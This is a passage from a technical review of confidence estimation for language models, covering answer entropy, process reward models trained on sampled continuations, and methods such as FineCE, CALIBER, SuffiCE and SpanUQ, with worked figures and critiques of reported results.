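In all four rows, the ECE of the answer-only scores is close to the share of wrong answers, as it would be if every answer got a confidence near 1. By the time the model writes the last number, the working above has largely determined it. After "51/3 =" the token "17" is almost certain, and if the total were wrong, the resulting wrong quotient would be just as certain.

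The whole-solution scores are better, but they barely change with the difficulty of the problems. When Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% on GSM8K to 35% on GSMHard, the ECE of the mean rose from 0.053 to 0.457. If the scores on GSMHard were too high throughout, they averaged about 0.81, close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K. The low ECE on GSM8K may therefore be partly a coincidence, with the typical token probability falling near the model's success rate on those problems.

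A small set of labeled answers can correct the scale. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases and maps each score to the accuracy observed around it. Fifty labeled solutions were often enough. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, it reduced the ECE of the answer-only mean from 0.622 to 0.064, but the curve fitted on GSMHard increased the same model's ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Such a curve also never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't fix a poor ranking.

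Averaging over the text helps here, although token entropy did poorly on long descriptions of images. One study uses ECE and the other mainly AUROC, so their numbers aren't comparable. The texts also differ. The steps of a solution all lead to one result, so doubt at any step may bear on that result, while a description makes many claims that can be true or false separately.

P(True) is the model's probability that its finished answer is correct. It is computed from the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" after the model is asked whether the answer is correct. In the study by Seifi and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.72 on long image descriptions. P(True) normally requires the model to reread the original question and its answer. Ma and colleagues instead appended the True/False question directly to the solution the model had just written, which gave a similar ECE and reduced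 the additional tokens to process by 88%.

### When falling entropy means progress

Some systems stop a model's reasoning once its entropy falls below a threshold, on the assumption that lower entropy means the model is closer to the right answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, ask when that is justified. (This is a separate paper from the one on rescues and detours.) Their entropy concerns final answers instead of next tokens. For a prefix, it is

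H(A) = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability that a continuation ends in the answer a. The two kinds of entropy can differ widely. A model may be certain that the next word is "miles" and have no settled answer, or it may be sure of the answer and undecided about how to phrase the next line.

Answer entropy can fall as continuations converge on a wrong answer. Suppose 8 of 16 continuations of the mileage problem end in the correct answer, 17, and the other 8 end in 51 because they skip the division. The entropy is 0.69. If 15 of 16 continuations end in 17 after the next step, the entropy falls to 0.23. It also falls to 0.23 if 15 end in 51 and one ends in 17, but the estimated success probability then drops from 0.5 to 0.06.

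The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption is the condition that rules out this second case on average. Among the steps that reduce the answer entropy, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability must rise in expectation:

E[log p(a*) after the step − log p(a*) before it | entropy falls] > 0

Individual steps may still go wrong, and the condition doesn't restrict steps that leave the entropy unchanged or increase it. But the logarithm penalizes errors heavily. In the example, the good step gains 0.63 and the bad one loses 2.08, so if these were the only two kinds of step, more than about 77% would have to be good for the condition to hold.

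Checking this at every step would take too many samples, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues test a related pattern. For each question, the model writes one solution. At regularly spaced points, they sample 16 continuations and count the final answers, which gives estimates of both the entropy and p(a*). They then compute the correlation, along each solution, between the entropy and −log p(a*). A positive value means that the entropy tends to fall as the correct answer becomes more probable. The table shows the average correlations for four of the models, before and after instruction tuning, on GSM8K and on algebra problems from the harder MATH set:

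| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 | 0.52 | −0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to make text predictable, while later training on correct solutions ties predictability to correctness. When the untuned Gemma-2-2B was trained on worked GSM8K solutions, its correlation rose from negative to positive, which supports this explanation. The correlation also depends on token order, since shuffling the tokens of each prefix reduced it from 0.74 to about zero for the tuned Qwen2.5-3B. Using 32 continuations instead of 16 did not change the overall pattern.

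The Qwen models fit the explanation less well, since their correlations on GSM8K were already high before tuning. Perhaps their pretraining text contained many correct worked solutions. Accuracy alone could also produce part of the pattern. If a model already leans towards the correct answer, putting more probability on that answer both lowers the entropy and raises p(a*), so models that solve more problems should show higher correlations.

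Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expect the link to fail in models that have only been pretrained, on problems unlike the training data, under adversarial inputs, and on tasks beyond the model's ability. The MATH results mostly fit the last of these. The most extreme case is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for reasoning, which had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH. Difficulty may not be the only reason, because the experiment limited generations to 600 tokens and counted every output without a readable answer as the same null answer. If long solutions ran into the limit, the entropy could fall simply because more and more continuations ended without an answer.

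## Training a scorer on sampled continuations

A trained scorer learns from whether sampled answers are correct instead of relying on token probabilities. For questions with known answers, the language model completes the same partial answer several times, and the share of correct completions becomes the label for that partial answer. Once trained, the scorer can rate new text without further sampling.

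### Verifiers, P(IK) and step labels

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early scorer of unfinished answers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which also introduced the GSM8K problems. They trained a model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labeled each one by whether its final answer was correct. Then they trained a second model, the verifier, to predict this label after every token of the solution.

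Every token in a solution gets that solution's label, so each prefix is labeled 0 or 1 based on a single continuation. One outcome is a very poor estimate of a prefix's probability of success. But the 100 solutions to a problem overlap, especially near the start. When similar openings lead to different outcomes, the scorer's best prediction is the fraction that succeeded.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained a verifier that predicts only at the last token. It learned faster but soon overfitted, and the token-by-token verifier ended up better at picking correct solutions. They suspect that predicting throughout the solution pushes the verifier to judge the reasoning rather than memorize final answers. They used the scores only to choose among candidate solutions, so the scores had to rank solutions well but didn't have to be calibrated. Beyond about 400 candidates per problem, the choices got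 worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question to train a model to predict P(IK), the probability that it will answer the question correctly. If 20 were correct, the training set got 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", which has the same effect as a single label of 2/3. They considered using either a value head, an added output layer that turns the model's internal activations into a number, or a percentage that the model writes as text. Early tests of the written percentage showed no major gains, so they continued with the value head.

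The paper's largest model, trained only on trivia questions, separated trivia questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. On GSM8K, which it hadn't trained on, the AUROC was 0.624. Adding three other kinds of task to the training raised this to 0.752, but the model's confidence scores on GSM8K went from mostly too low to too high. A footnote credits Owain Evans with an example of how a model can be right without knowing the answer. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and names a random whole number in that range, it will be right about three quarters of the time.

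*Math-Shepherd* (2023) moved the sampling to the steps of a solution. The model LLemma-7B wrote eight completions from the end of each step, and the step was labeled "has potential" if at least one completion reached the correct answer and "no potential" otherwise. The scorer learned to output one of two special tokens, one for each label. This produced labels for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems without human annotation.

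### What sampled labels get wrong

*Math-Shepherd*'s labels are called hard labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) sets them beside soft labels. If c of K continuations are correct, then

soft label = c/K

hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

Only the soft label estimates the success probability. If the true probability is p, the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With eight continuations, that is 0.57 for p = 0.1 and 0.94 for p = 0.3. A scorer that fits hard labels perfectly would output these higher values instead of p. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues found that process reward models, including one from *Math-Shepherd*, overestimate the probability of success.

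Park and colleagues correct such a scorer by sampling new continuations, measuring the success rate for each prefix and retraining only the output layer. The new layer predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. If the 10% quantile is accurate, the true rate lies above it in nine cases out of ten, so this quantile can serve as a cautious score. Rescaling the old scores with a temperature wasn't enough to correct them.

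Labeling steps also takes a lot of sampling. A ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 generations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM avoids most of them with binary search. The method tests a step in the middle and continues in the half that must contain the first error, so ten steps need about four tests. But this assumes that every prefix before the error is good and every prefix after it is bad. Success probabilities can fall and recover, so each position of interest needs its own estimate.

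In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared sampled labels with human ones by training scorers on three kinds of label and testing them on two tasks. In the first, ProcessBench, a scorer has to find the first wrong step of a solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones. In the second task, the scorer has to pick the best of eight solutions.

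| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The three scorers rank in the opposite order on the two tasks, although the differences in the last column are small. A majority vote among the eight solutions did better than all three, with 66.2. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the poor F1 to the labels, because sampled continuations measure the chance of still reaching the right answer, while ProcessBench tests whether a step is correct. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the scorer trained on sampled labels did better than the one trained on human labels, with 74.0 against 68.2, but on the much harder Omni-MATH problems it scored 19.8 against 44.3.

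*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also found that errors in sampled labels varied with how hard the question was for the model. It compared sampled labels with human annotations of 3,400 ProcessBench solutions. Some labels placed the first error too early because the model failed to reach the correct answer even from a correct prefix, mostly on questions it rarely solved. Others placed the error too late because the model repaired the mistake in at least one continuation. With a strong Qwen model, these late labels clustered on questions it usually solved.

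To make the labels less dependent on the sampling model, Ding and colleagues divide the success rate from the prefix by the success rate from the question alone, capped at 1. A prefix with a rate of 0.3 on a question with a rate of 0.5 gets a label of 0.6. They also soften the labels just before the detected error and keep only questions that the model solves often enough. Together, these changes raised the F1 on ProcessBench from 19.9 to 59.1.

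For a confidence score, the same division would be a mistake. If the model succeeds from a prefix three times in ten, the right label is 0.3, regardless of how often a stronger model would succeed. Much of what these studies call noise is the difference between the probability of success and the correctness of a step, so it isn't an error for a scorer meant to predict the probability of success. Small samples still add random error to that scorer's labels.

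### How FineCE builds its training data

For each question with a known answer, the procedure of Han and colleagues runs as follows:

1. The model writes k = 30 complete answers at a high temperature. The share of correct answers is the label of the question.
2. The procedure cuts each answer off partway and groups the 30 fragments into m clusters by meaning.
3. From each cluster, it takes the most central fragment as a representative. The model writes 30 continuations from the question and this fragment, and the share of correct ones is the fragment's label.
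4. The procedure cuts these continuations off in turn and keeps the most central result on each branch, from which the model again writes 30 continuations. This repeats up to a maximum of T truncations.
5. Every complete answer enters the training set with a label of 1.0 if it is correct and 0.0 if not.

If a prefix's label is the share of k independent samples that succeed, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true probability of success. With 30 samples, the standard error is 0.09 when p is 0.5 and 0.05 when p is 0.9. A prefix with a p of 0.5 will get a label between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of cases. With eight samples, as in *Math-Shepherd*, the standard error for the same prefix would be 0.18.

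These errors are less harmful than they look, because they average out. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, give the reason for a scorer trained with the cross-entropy loss

L = −p̂ log c − (1 − p̂) log(1 − c)

where p̂ is the observed share and c the score. The loss is linear in p̂, and p̂ equals the true success probability on average, so the expected loss is lowest when c is the true success probability. With limited data, however, a large model may learn the accidental errors of individual labels. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) raises this objection and proposes to treat each label as a count of successes in N trials. For a scorer that outputs a single probability, this makes little difference, because the negative log-likelihood of the count is N times the loss above, plus a constant. It can help if the scorer also estimates how reliable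 its score is.

More samples wouldn't remove the effect of temperature. The labels hold only for the high temperature used in sampling, and the model may later write its answers at a lower one.

The clustering exists to save computation. If the model wrote 30 continuations from a fragment of every single answer, and did so after each truncation, the number of generations per question would be k + k² + … + k^(T+1). For k = 30 and three truncations, that is 837,930. With five clusters at every level, it falls to k(1 + m + m² + m³) = 4,680. Keeping only one fragment per branch after the first clustering reduces it to

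k(1 + mT) = 30 × (1 + 5 × 3) = 480

Han and colleagues state that k is 30 but give no values for m and T, so five clusters and three truncations are only an example. Their printed algorithm also runs one round fewer than the formula implies, which would reduce the total from 480 generations per problem to 330. At 480, the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K would require 3.6 million generations. Each problem would contribute 15 labeled partial answers and up to 480 complete ones.

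Using the central fragment to represent each cluster may distort the training set, because fragments that are close in meaning can have very different chances of success. In the mileage problem, "12 + 18 + 21 = 51" and "12 + 18 + 21 = 50" could easily share a cluster, but only the first is a step toward the correct answer, 17. If the central fragment is the correct one, the scorer is never trained on the wrong one as a partial answer. Han and colleagues justify the clustering by observing that inputs with identical prefixes lead to similar distributions over what comes next. But the fragments in a cluster are only similar, and the paper doesn't report how much success rates vary within clusters.

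The procedure also ignores cluster sizes. Suppose one cluster contains 20 of the 30 fragments and has a success probability of 0.9, and the other ten fragments form four clusters with a probability of 0.3 each. The model then succeeds with probability (20 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3)/30 = 0.7, but the five representatives have an average label of (0.9 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.42. Each label is still a fair estimate for its own fragment, but a scorer that can't tell the fragments apart would learn a value closer to 0.42 than to 0.7. Rare kinds of opening therefore get too much weight, while unusual fragments within a cluster are left out.

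### Writing the score or adding an output

FineCE's scorer is the language model itself after further training. Given a prompt with the question, the steps so far, and a request for a confidence score, the model learns to write a number such as 0.7. The alternative is a classification head, an extra output layer that assigns the text to one of several confidence levels. A head can produce a score at every token while the model writes, whereas a written score needs an extra prompt and a short generation each time confidence is checked.

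Han and colleagues compared a head with a written score on GSM8K, using Llama2-13B and the same amount of training data for both. The head did clearly worse, so they chose the written score. But the comparison covers one model, one dataset and only finished answers, so it doesn't show which design is better for prefixes. A larger training set could also have changed the outcome, because a head starts untrained, while the language model can already write numbers. The early tests by Kadavath and colleagues had found no major advantage for written percentages.

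When a model writes its score as a number, training on text rewards it for matching the label's exact digits, not for being close. If the label is 0.7, probability placed on 0.6 is penalized as much as the same probability placed on 0.1. The most probable number also may not be the average. If seven of ten similar finished answers are correct, seven have the label 1.0 and three have 0.0, so the most probable output is 1.0. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, would give 0.7.

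Other methods compute confidence without having the model write digits. *GrACE* (2026) adds a special token to the vocabulary and uses the similarity between this token's embedding (the vector that represents it in the model) and the model's latest internal activations as the confidence score. This gives a score during generation without extra samples or a second model. Li and colleagues read the score from the probabilities of two possible replies.

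### FineCE's results

Han and colleagues tested three models on six datasets. The main results are for the trained scorer alone, without backward confidence integration (BCI), which revises a score using text sampled after it. The baselines for partial answers were Multi-Step, in which the model states a confidence for each step, and LECO, which computes one from token probabilities. The baseline for questions was P(IK), and the four baselines for finished answers included semantic entropy.

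The table gives the AUROC on GSM8K in percent, so 50 is chance level. "Baseline" stands for the best baseline at that position.

| Model and method | Question only | First paragraph | Last paragraph but one | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, FineCE | 67.3 | 73.8 | 77.7 | 77.8 |
| Llama2-13B, baseline | 64.8 | 60.5 | 59.5 | 68.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B, FineCE | 76.4 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 77.1 |
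| Llama3.1-8B, baseline | 72.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FineCE | 72.3 | 66.8 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, baseline | 68.3 | 64.7 | 65.3 | 72.2 |

When scoring confidence after the first paragraph of an answer, FineCE had a higher AUROC and a lower ECE than both baselines in all 18 combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage in AUROC ranged from 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K to 14.7 points for Llama2-13B on TriviaQA. With Llama2-13B on GSM8K, its ECE was 9.3, compared with 19.2 for the better baseline. For questions and finished answers, FineCE came first in 70 of 72 comparisons.

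FineCE outperforms the baselines in these data, but the cause is unclear. Multi-Step and LECO don't learn from sampled continuations. The obvious comparison would have been a process reward model trained on labels from sampled continuations. Without it, we can't tell from the results whether FineCE's way of choosing prefixes is better than simpler schemes.

FineCE's scores for partial answers also look less impressive next to its scores for the question alone. A good scorer should rank answers at least as well when it has more text. But the AUROC after the first paragraph was lower than for the question alone in 15 of the 18 combinations, and just before the last paragraph it was still lower in 13. The exception is Llama2-13B on GSM8K, where the AUROC rises steadily. If Han and colleagues measured both kinds of score against the same outcomes, then in most cases reading the beginning of the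 answer made the scorer less accurate. Perhaps 15 or so partial answers per question are too few, or the representatives differ too much from the openings that the model writes in use.

Han and colleagues write that FineCE's AUROC is consistently above 70, but this holds only for the average over the positions in an answer, which they report separately. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, that average is 76.4, about ten points higher than the AUROC at either of the two positions in the table. Either the scores in the middle of an answer were much better than those near its ends, or the average combines the scores before computing the AUROC. Han and colleagues don't explain which. They also report two values for the first-paragraph ECE of Llama2-13B on CommonsenseQA, 18.3 in the main results and 26.8 in a comparison of check positions.

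#### The cost in accuracy

According to the main text, the improvements come without a loss of answer accuracy, thanks to replayed data and a careful mix of training examples. The appendix contradicts this for two of the three models:

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Average of six datasets before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 72.8 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 73.4 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
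| Llama2-13B | 31.0 | 33.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

A drop of ten or eleven points on GSM8K would rule out this kind of training for most uses. P(IK) lowered accuracy even more in the same comparison, to 57.4 on GSM8K for Llama3.1-8B, so the problem isn't specific to FineCE.

The drop in accuracy may also affect calibration, because the labels describe the model before training. If the trained model writes the answers and its accuracy is 11 percentage points lower, the labels are too high for it by about that much on average. The ECE values for the question alone are consistent with this. They are 13.5 for Llama3.1-8B and 11.4 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 8.9 for Llama2-13B, which lost no accuracy. Three models are far too few to confirm it, and labels sampled at a high temperature may instead be too low. A simple remedy would be to let the original model write and use the trained copy only for scoring,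 though this would require keeping two models in memory.

#### New tasks and open questions

On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions not used in training, Llama2-13B's scores still rose with the accuracy of its answers. The method did poorly on open-ended requests. Han and colleagues took 300 questions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and compared Llama2-7B's scores with GPT-4's ratings of its answers. The ECE was 65.66. A scorer that always outputs 0.5 can't have an ECE above 50, so FineCE's scores were less well calibrated to these ratings than a constant 0.5 would have been.

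Han and colleagues point out that the scorer was not trained on GPT-4's ratings. That is a fair explanation, because the scorer had learned to predict agreement with a reference answer, and a question such as how to stay healthy has none. One could instead train a scorer on ratings of sampled continuations, but its scores would predict the judge's opinion. The paper gives only the ECE for this test, so we don't know whether the scores at least ranked the answers sensibly.

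All these figures come from FineCE's developers, who have published their code. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

### Different labels before and after reasoning

FineCE labels questions with a success rate and finished answers with 0 or 1. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) centres its method on this difference. Its model states one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers.

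The training uses reinforcement learning. For every question, the model writes N responses, and training makes those with a higher reward than the others more likely. Both confidence scores add to the reward of a response:

reward before reasoning = 1 − (score − share of correct responses)²

reward after the answer = 1 − (score − correctness of this response)²

Suppose 7 of 10 responses are correct. The target confidence before reasoning is 0.7 in all ten, while the target after the answer is 1 in the seven correct responses and 0 in the other three. A third part of the reward is for correct answers, because otherwise the model could earn a high reward by giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. A final part rewards keeping to the required format.

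The early score can be trained on the correctness of a single response (0 or 1) or on the share of correct responses. The success rate minimizes the expected squared error with either target, because it is the average of the zeros and ones. Finlay and colleagues consider the single-response target a mismatch, but it is only noisier. After the answer, the choice of target changes what the model learns. If the target were 0.7 for all ten responses, the model would learn to give its three wrong answers the same confidence as the seven correct ones.

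CALIBER was compared with methods that give only one score, all under the same training conditions. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its ECE on BigMathDigits, a set of mathematics problems, was 52.5% lower than that of the best of these methods. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it had the best ECE, but other methods matched or beat it on the remaining measures. It had the best ECE and Brier score on two of three datasets of questions unlike the training data.

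The small loss of accuracy suggests that rewarding correct answers during the same training can prevent much of the damage seen with FineCE, although the models and data differ too much for a direct comparison. CALIBER has no scores for partial answers, so the difference between its two scores shows only how much the model's confidence changed over its whole reasoning.

### Success rates under changing evidence

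A success rate can also change because of text that the model didn't write. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li and colleagues vary the evidence that a model receives with a question, for example the results of medical tests. Their method, SuffiCE, samples ten answers for each combination of question and evidence and takes the share of correct ones as the label. A prompt then asks the model whether it has enough information to answer correctly, and offers two replies: A to answer now and S to seek more information. The score is

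c = P(A) / (P(A) + P(S))

where both probabilities refer to the first token of the reply. Training adjusts the model until this value matches the success rate.

One of the cases is a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a disorder in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The X-ray shows an obstruction, but only the biopsy settles the diagnosis. These are the values for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Evidence | Success rate | Score before training | Score after training |
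|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The untrained score is close to 1 throughout, so it would never prompt the model to ask for the biopsy. The trained score would do so at any threshold between 0.51 and 0.97, but it is still too high when only the history is available, and it doesn't reflect the difference between 0.20 and 0.40.

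The same case shows why calibration over a whole dataset isn't enough. The average success rate of the five rows is 0.6, so a scorer that gave every row 0.6 would be calibrated, but its scores wouldn't show when to stop gathering evidence. Its mean squared error would be 0.11, compared with 0.02 for the trained scores. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error always splits into the error in each problem's average and the error in following changes within a problem. To test how well a scorer follows these changes, they compute the correlation between changes in the score and changes in the success rate as evidence is added.

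They tested four models on two sets of clinical cases and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The following results are for Qwen3.5-9B on MuSiQue. The rescaled scores come from a fitted curve that keeps the scores in the same order.

| Method | Brier score | AUROC | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.197 | 0.752 | 0.356 |
| Untrained, rescaled | 0.099 | 0.752 | 0.389 |
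| SuffiCE | 0.078 | 0.828 | 0.666 |

The Brier score here compares each score with the success rate of ten samples instead of a single outcome. Across all models and datasets, SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the untrained scores, but only by 5% to 28% compared with the rescaled ones. Rescaling alone could therefore have produced most of the improvement in the table. It could not have produced the gain in the last column, which is the one that matters for deciding whether to gather more evidence.

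Some MuSiQue questions require a chain of three facts, each needed to look up the next. Given only the first two facts, the model answered correctly just 6% of the time, but its score before training was 0.71. After training, the score was 0.16, and it rose only when the last fact was present. A scorer trained only on questions with complete evidence did worse on every measure. For FineCE, this suggests that labels from several points in the same answer are worth collecting, as long as they include the points where the success probability changes.

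Each test set has only 60 to 80 problems, although every problem appears with several combinations of evidence. Li and colleagues prepared these combinations in advance, so the model never chose which evidence to ask for.

In a further experiment, they trained Qwen models to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without seeing its answers. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, did at least as well on the Brier score as Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own success. The smallest, with 4 billion, did clearly worse. Han and colleagues had found that labels from another model can harm FineCE's calibration when the two models differ in accuracy. This is consistent with the Qwen result, because the Qwen scorers were trained on labels from the model whose success they were predicting. A scorer can evidently be a separate model if it is capable enough and its labels come from the model that writes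 the answers.

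## Scoring spans and individual claims

A success probability suits a text that leads to one answer, but it can't show which statements in a biography are false. Suppose a model writes 15 claims about a person, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true. If success means that all 15 are true, its probability starts at 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46. If the first three claims are true and the fourth is false, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, whether or not the remaining claims are true. If success means that at least 12 claims are true, the same error is hard to notice because it lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.985.

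Sampling continuations doesn't help either, because every continuation contains the false claim, and somebody still has to check that claim to decide whether the text succeeded. Scoring each claim separately requires finding where it begins and ends, and labeling a very large number of claims.

### Labels from disagreement among samples

SpanUQ, which scored the sentence about Marie Curie, gets its labels from the model's own samples. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts, including search questions, trivia, requests for biographies and questions that need a long explanation. For each prompt, their procedure has five steps:

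1. The model writes one response, always choosing the most probable token. This is the response to be labeled.
2. The model writes 20 more responses at a temperature of 1.
3. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, splits the first response into claims and records the position of each claim in the text.
4. For every claim and every one of the 20 samples, the judge decides whether the sample supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
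5. The label is the share of contradictions among the samples that take a position:

uncertainty = contradicted / (supported + contradicted)

Suppose the response says that Curie won the prize in 1901, and that 11 samples give a different year, 3 give 1901 and 6 give no year. The label is 11/(3 + 11) = 0.79.

Leaving out samples that don't mention a claim matters most for details that few responses include. If four samples support a claim and 16 don't mention it, leaving out the 16 gives the claim an uncertainty of 0. The count that Ishii and colleagues used for triplets would give the same claim a confidence of 0.2, because it treats omissions like contradictions.

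However, some labels rest on very few samples. Zhang and colleagues write that one misjudged sample changes a label by at most 0.05, but this holds only when all 20 samples take a position. The maximum change rises to 0.07 when 14 do and 0.5 when only two do. The procedure also drops claims on which no sample takes a position, about 18,000 of 311,000. These could easily include details that the model invented once and never repeated, so the benchmark may leave out some of the claims that most need checking.

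Most of the remaining labels are extreme. About 62% are below 0.1 and 18% are above 0.9.

### Finding and scoring spans in one pass

Labeling needs 20 extra responses per prompt, but the trained scorer needs none. It is a probe with about 25 million parameters that reads the model's internal activations without changing the model. For Qwen3-14B, the probe averages the activations from layers 22, 24 and 26 of 40. In earlier tests of single layers, the signal was strongest in this region and weaker near the output, where the layers specialize in predicting the next token.

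The probe has 32 slots, each of which can hold one span. This design comes from DETR, a method for finding objects in images. Each slot uses the whole response to output a start, an end, a probability that it contains a real span, and an uncertainty score. Slots with a probability below 0.5 remain empty. During training, an algorithm pairs each labeled span with the slot that fits it best, so different slots learn to cover different parts of the text. Two slots can cover overlapping text, which matters because one word can belong to several claims. The probe runs its slots a second time with the first estimates as additional input and combines the two results.

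All this adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to write the response. However, the probe expresses the start and end of a span as fractions of the response's length, so it can't run until the response is complete. SpanUQ would need a different way of marking positions to flag doubtful spans while the model is still writing.

#### Why the score is a mixture

To score uncertainty, the probe predicts a probability distribution over possible labels and reports the distribution's mean. A Beta distribution is a natural building block because it covers exactly the range from 0 to 1, and two parameters determine its centre and width.

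A Beta distribution with a single peak fits these labels poorly because spans that give similar inputs to the probe can have labels near 0 or near 1. The peak would have to be in the middle, where there are few labels, or be so wide that it is uninformative. SpanUQ therefore mixes three Beta distributions. For one span, it might give a weight of 0.6 to a distribution with mean 0.03, 0.1 to one with mean 0.5 and 0.3 to one with mean 0.95. The score is then 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.95 ≈ 0.35.

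(Zhang and colleagues explain the mixture with a span that is correct in 70% of the samples. But such a span has only one label, 0.3. The two peaks appear across similar spans, not within one.)

Replacing one Beta distribution with three lowered the ECE from 0.052 to 0.020 and raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.933. Running the slots a second time improved both slightly further, to an ECE of 0.013 and an AUROC of 0.939.

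### How well the probe finds doubtful claims

The main comparison treats the labels from the samples as the truth and counts a span as wrong if its label is at least 0.5. The results are for Qwen3-14B. A rank correlation of 1 means the scores put the spans in the same order as the labels, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Method | AUROC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SpanUQ | 0.939 | 0.685 |
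| Simple probe, given the true span boundaries | 0.881 | 0.575 |
| HaloScope | 0.834 | 0.501 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.808 | 0.471 |
| Token entropy | 0.603 | 0.097 |
| P(True) | 0.526 | 0.087 |

HaloScope uses activations, and SelfCheckGPT compares a response with ten others. Both produce one score per response, which the test assigns to every span in that response, so neither can rank the spans within it. P(True) fails because the model answered "True" for 93.8% of the claims.

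The advantage over the simple probe is probably smaller than the six points in the table. The 0.939 comes from one training run, and the average over five runs was 0.930. In a separate test of which layers to use, a similar simple probe reached 0.904. With those figures, the much more complicated design would be ahead by only about three points. The simple probe, however, still needs someone to mark where the spans are.

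SpanUQ finds the spans itself, with an F1 of 0.910. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted spans that match a labeled one (0.857), and recall, the share of labeled spans that the probe finds (0.970). The best simple rule, a 20-token window that slides along the text, reached an F1 of 0.653. Treating each sentence as a span gave a recall of only 0.479, since many sentences contain several claims.

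A prediction counts as a match if its overlap with the true span is at least 30% of the text the two spans cover together. A predicted span of 20 tokens that contains a true span of six tokens would just pass. The F1 is therefore evidence that the probe finds the right area, which is enough to tell a reader where to look, but not that the highlighting begins and ends at the right word.

#### The test against human judgment

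The most informative result uses human labels rather than the labels from the samples. Five annotators, none of them authors of the paper, judged 2,000 spans as correct or incorrect and had to cite an outside source for each judgment. They found errors in 18.6% of the spans. Removing the 20% of spans that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain lowered the error rate to 10.5%. Removing the same share based on the simple probe's scores lowered it to 12.8%, and using token entropy lowered it to 15.2%.

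About 372 of the 2,000 spans were wrong. Dropping the 400 spans that SpanUQ flagged removed 204 of these errors and left 168 among the other 1,600 spans. So about half of the flagged spans were wrong, and they accounted for 55% of all errors. A perfect ranking would have caught every error, since there were fewer than 400. Dropping three fifths of the spans lowered the error rate to 6.3%.

### What consistency can't show

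The labels measure whether the model agrees with itself. The human judgments show how closely this follows the truth:

| Label | Spans | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% |

The error rate rises steadily and, in most rows, is close to the row's label. So on average, disagreement among samples predicts error well.

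It fails in both directions for individual claims. Of the 291 spans with a label of at least 0.5, 22.3% were correct. Zhang and colleagues examined 45 of these correct spans and found that in 40 the samples did contradict each other. The model had happened to produce a correct claim that it doesn't produce reliably. A warning is defensible there, although a reader who checks the claim will find no error.

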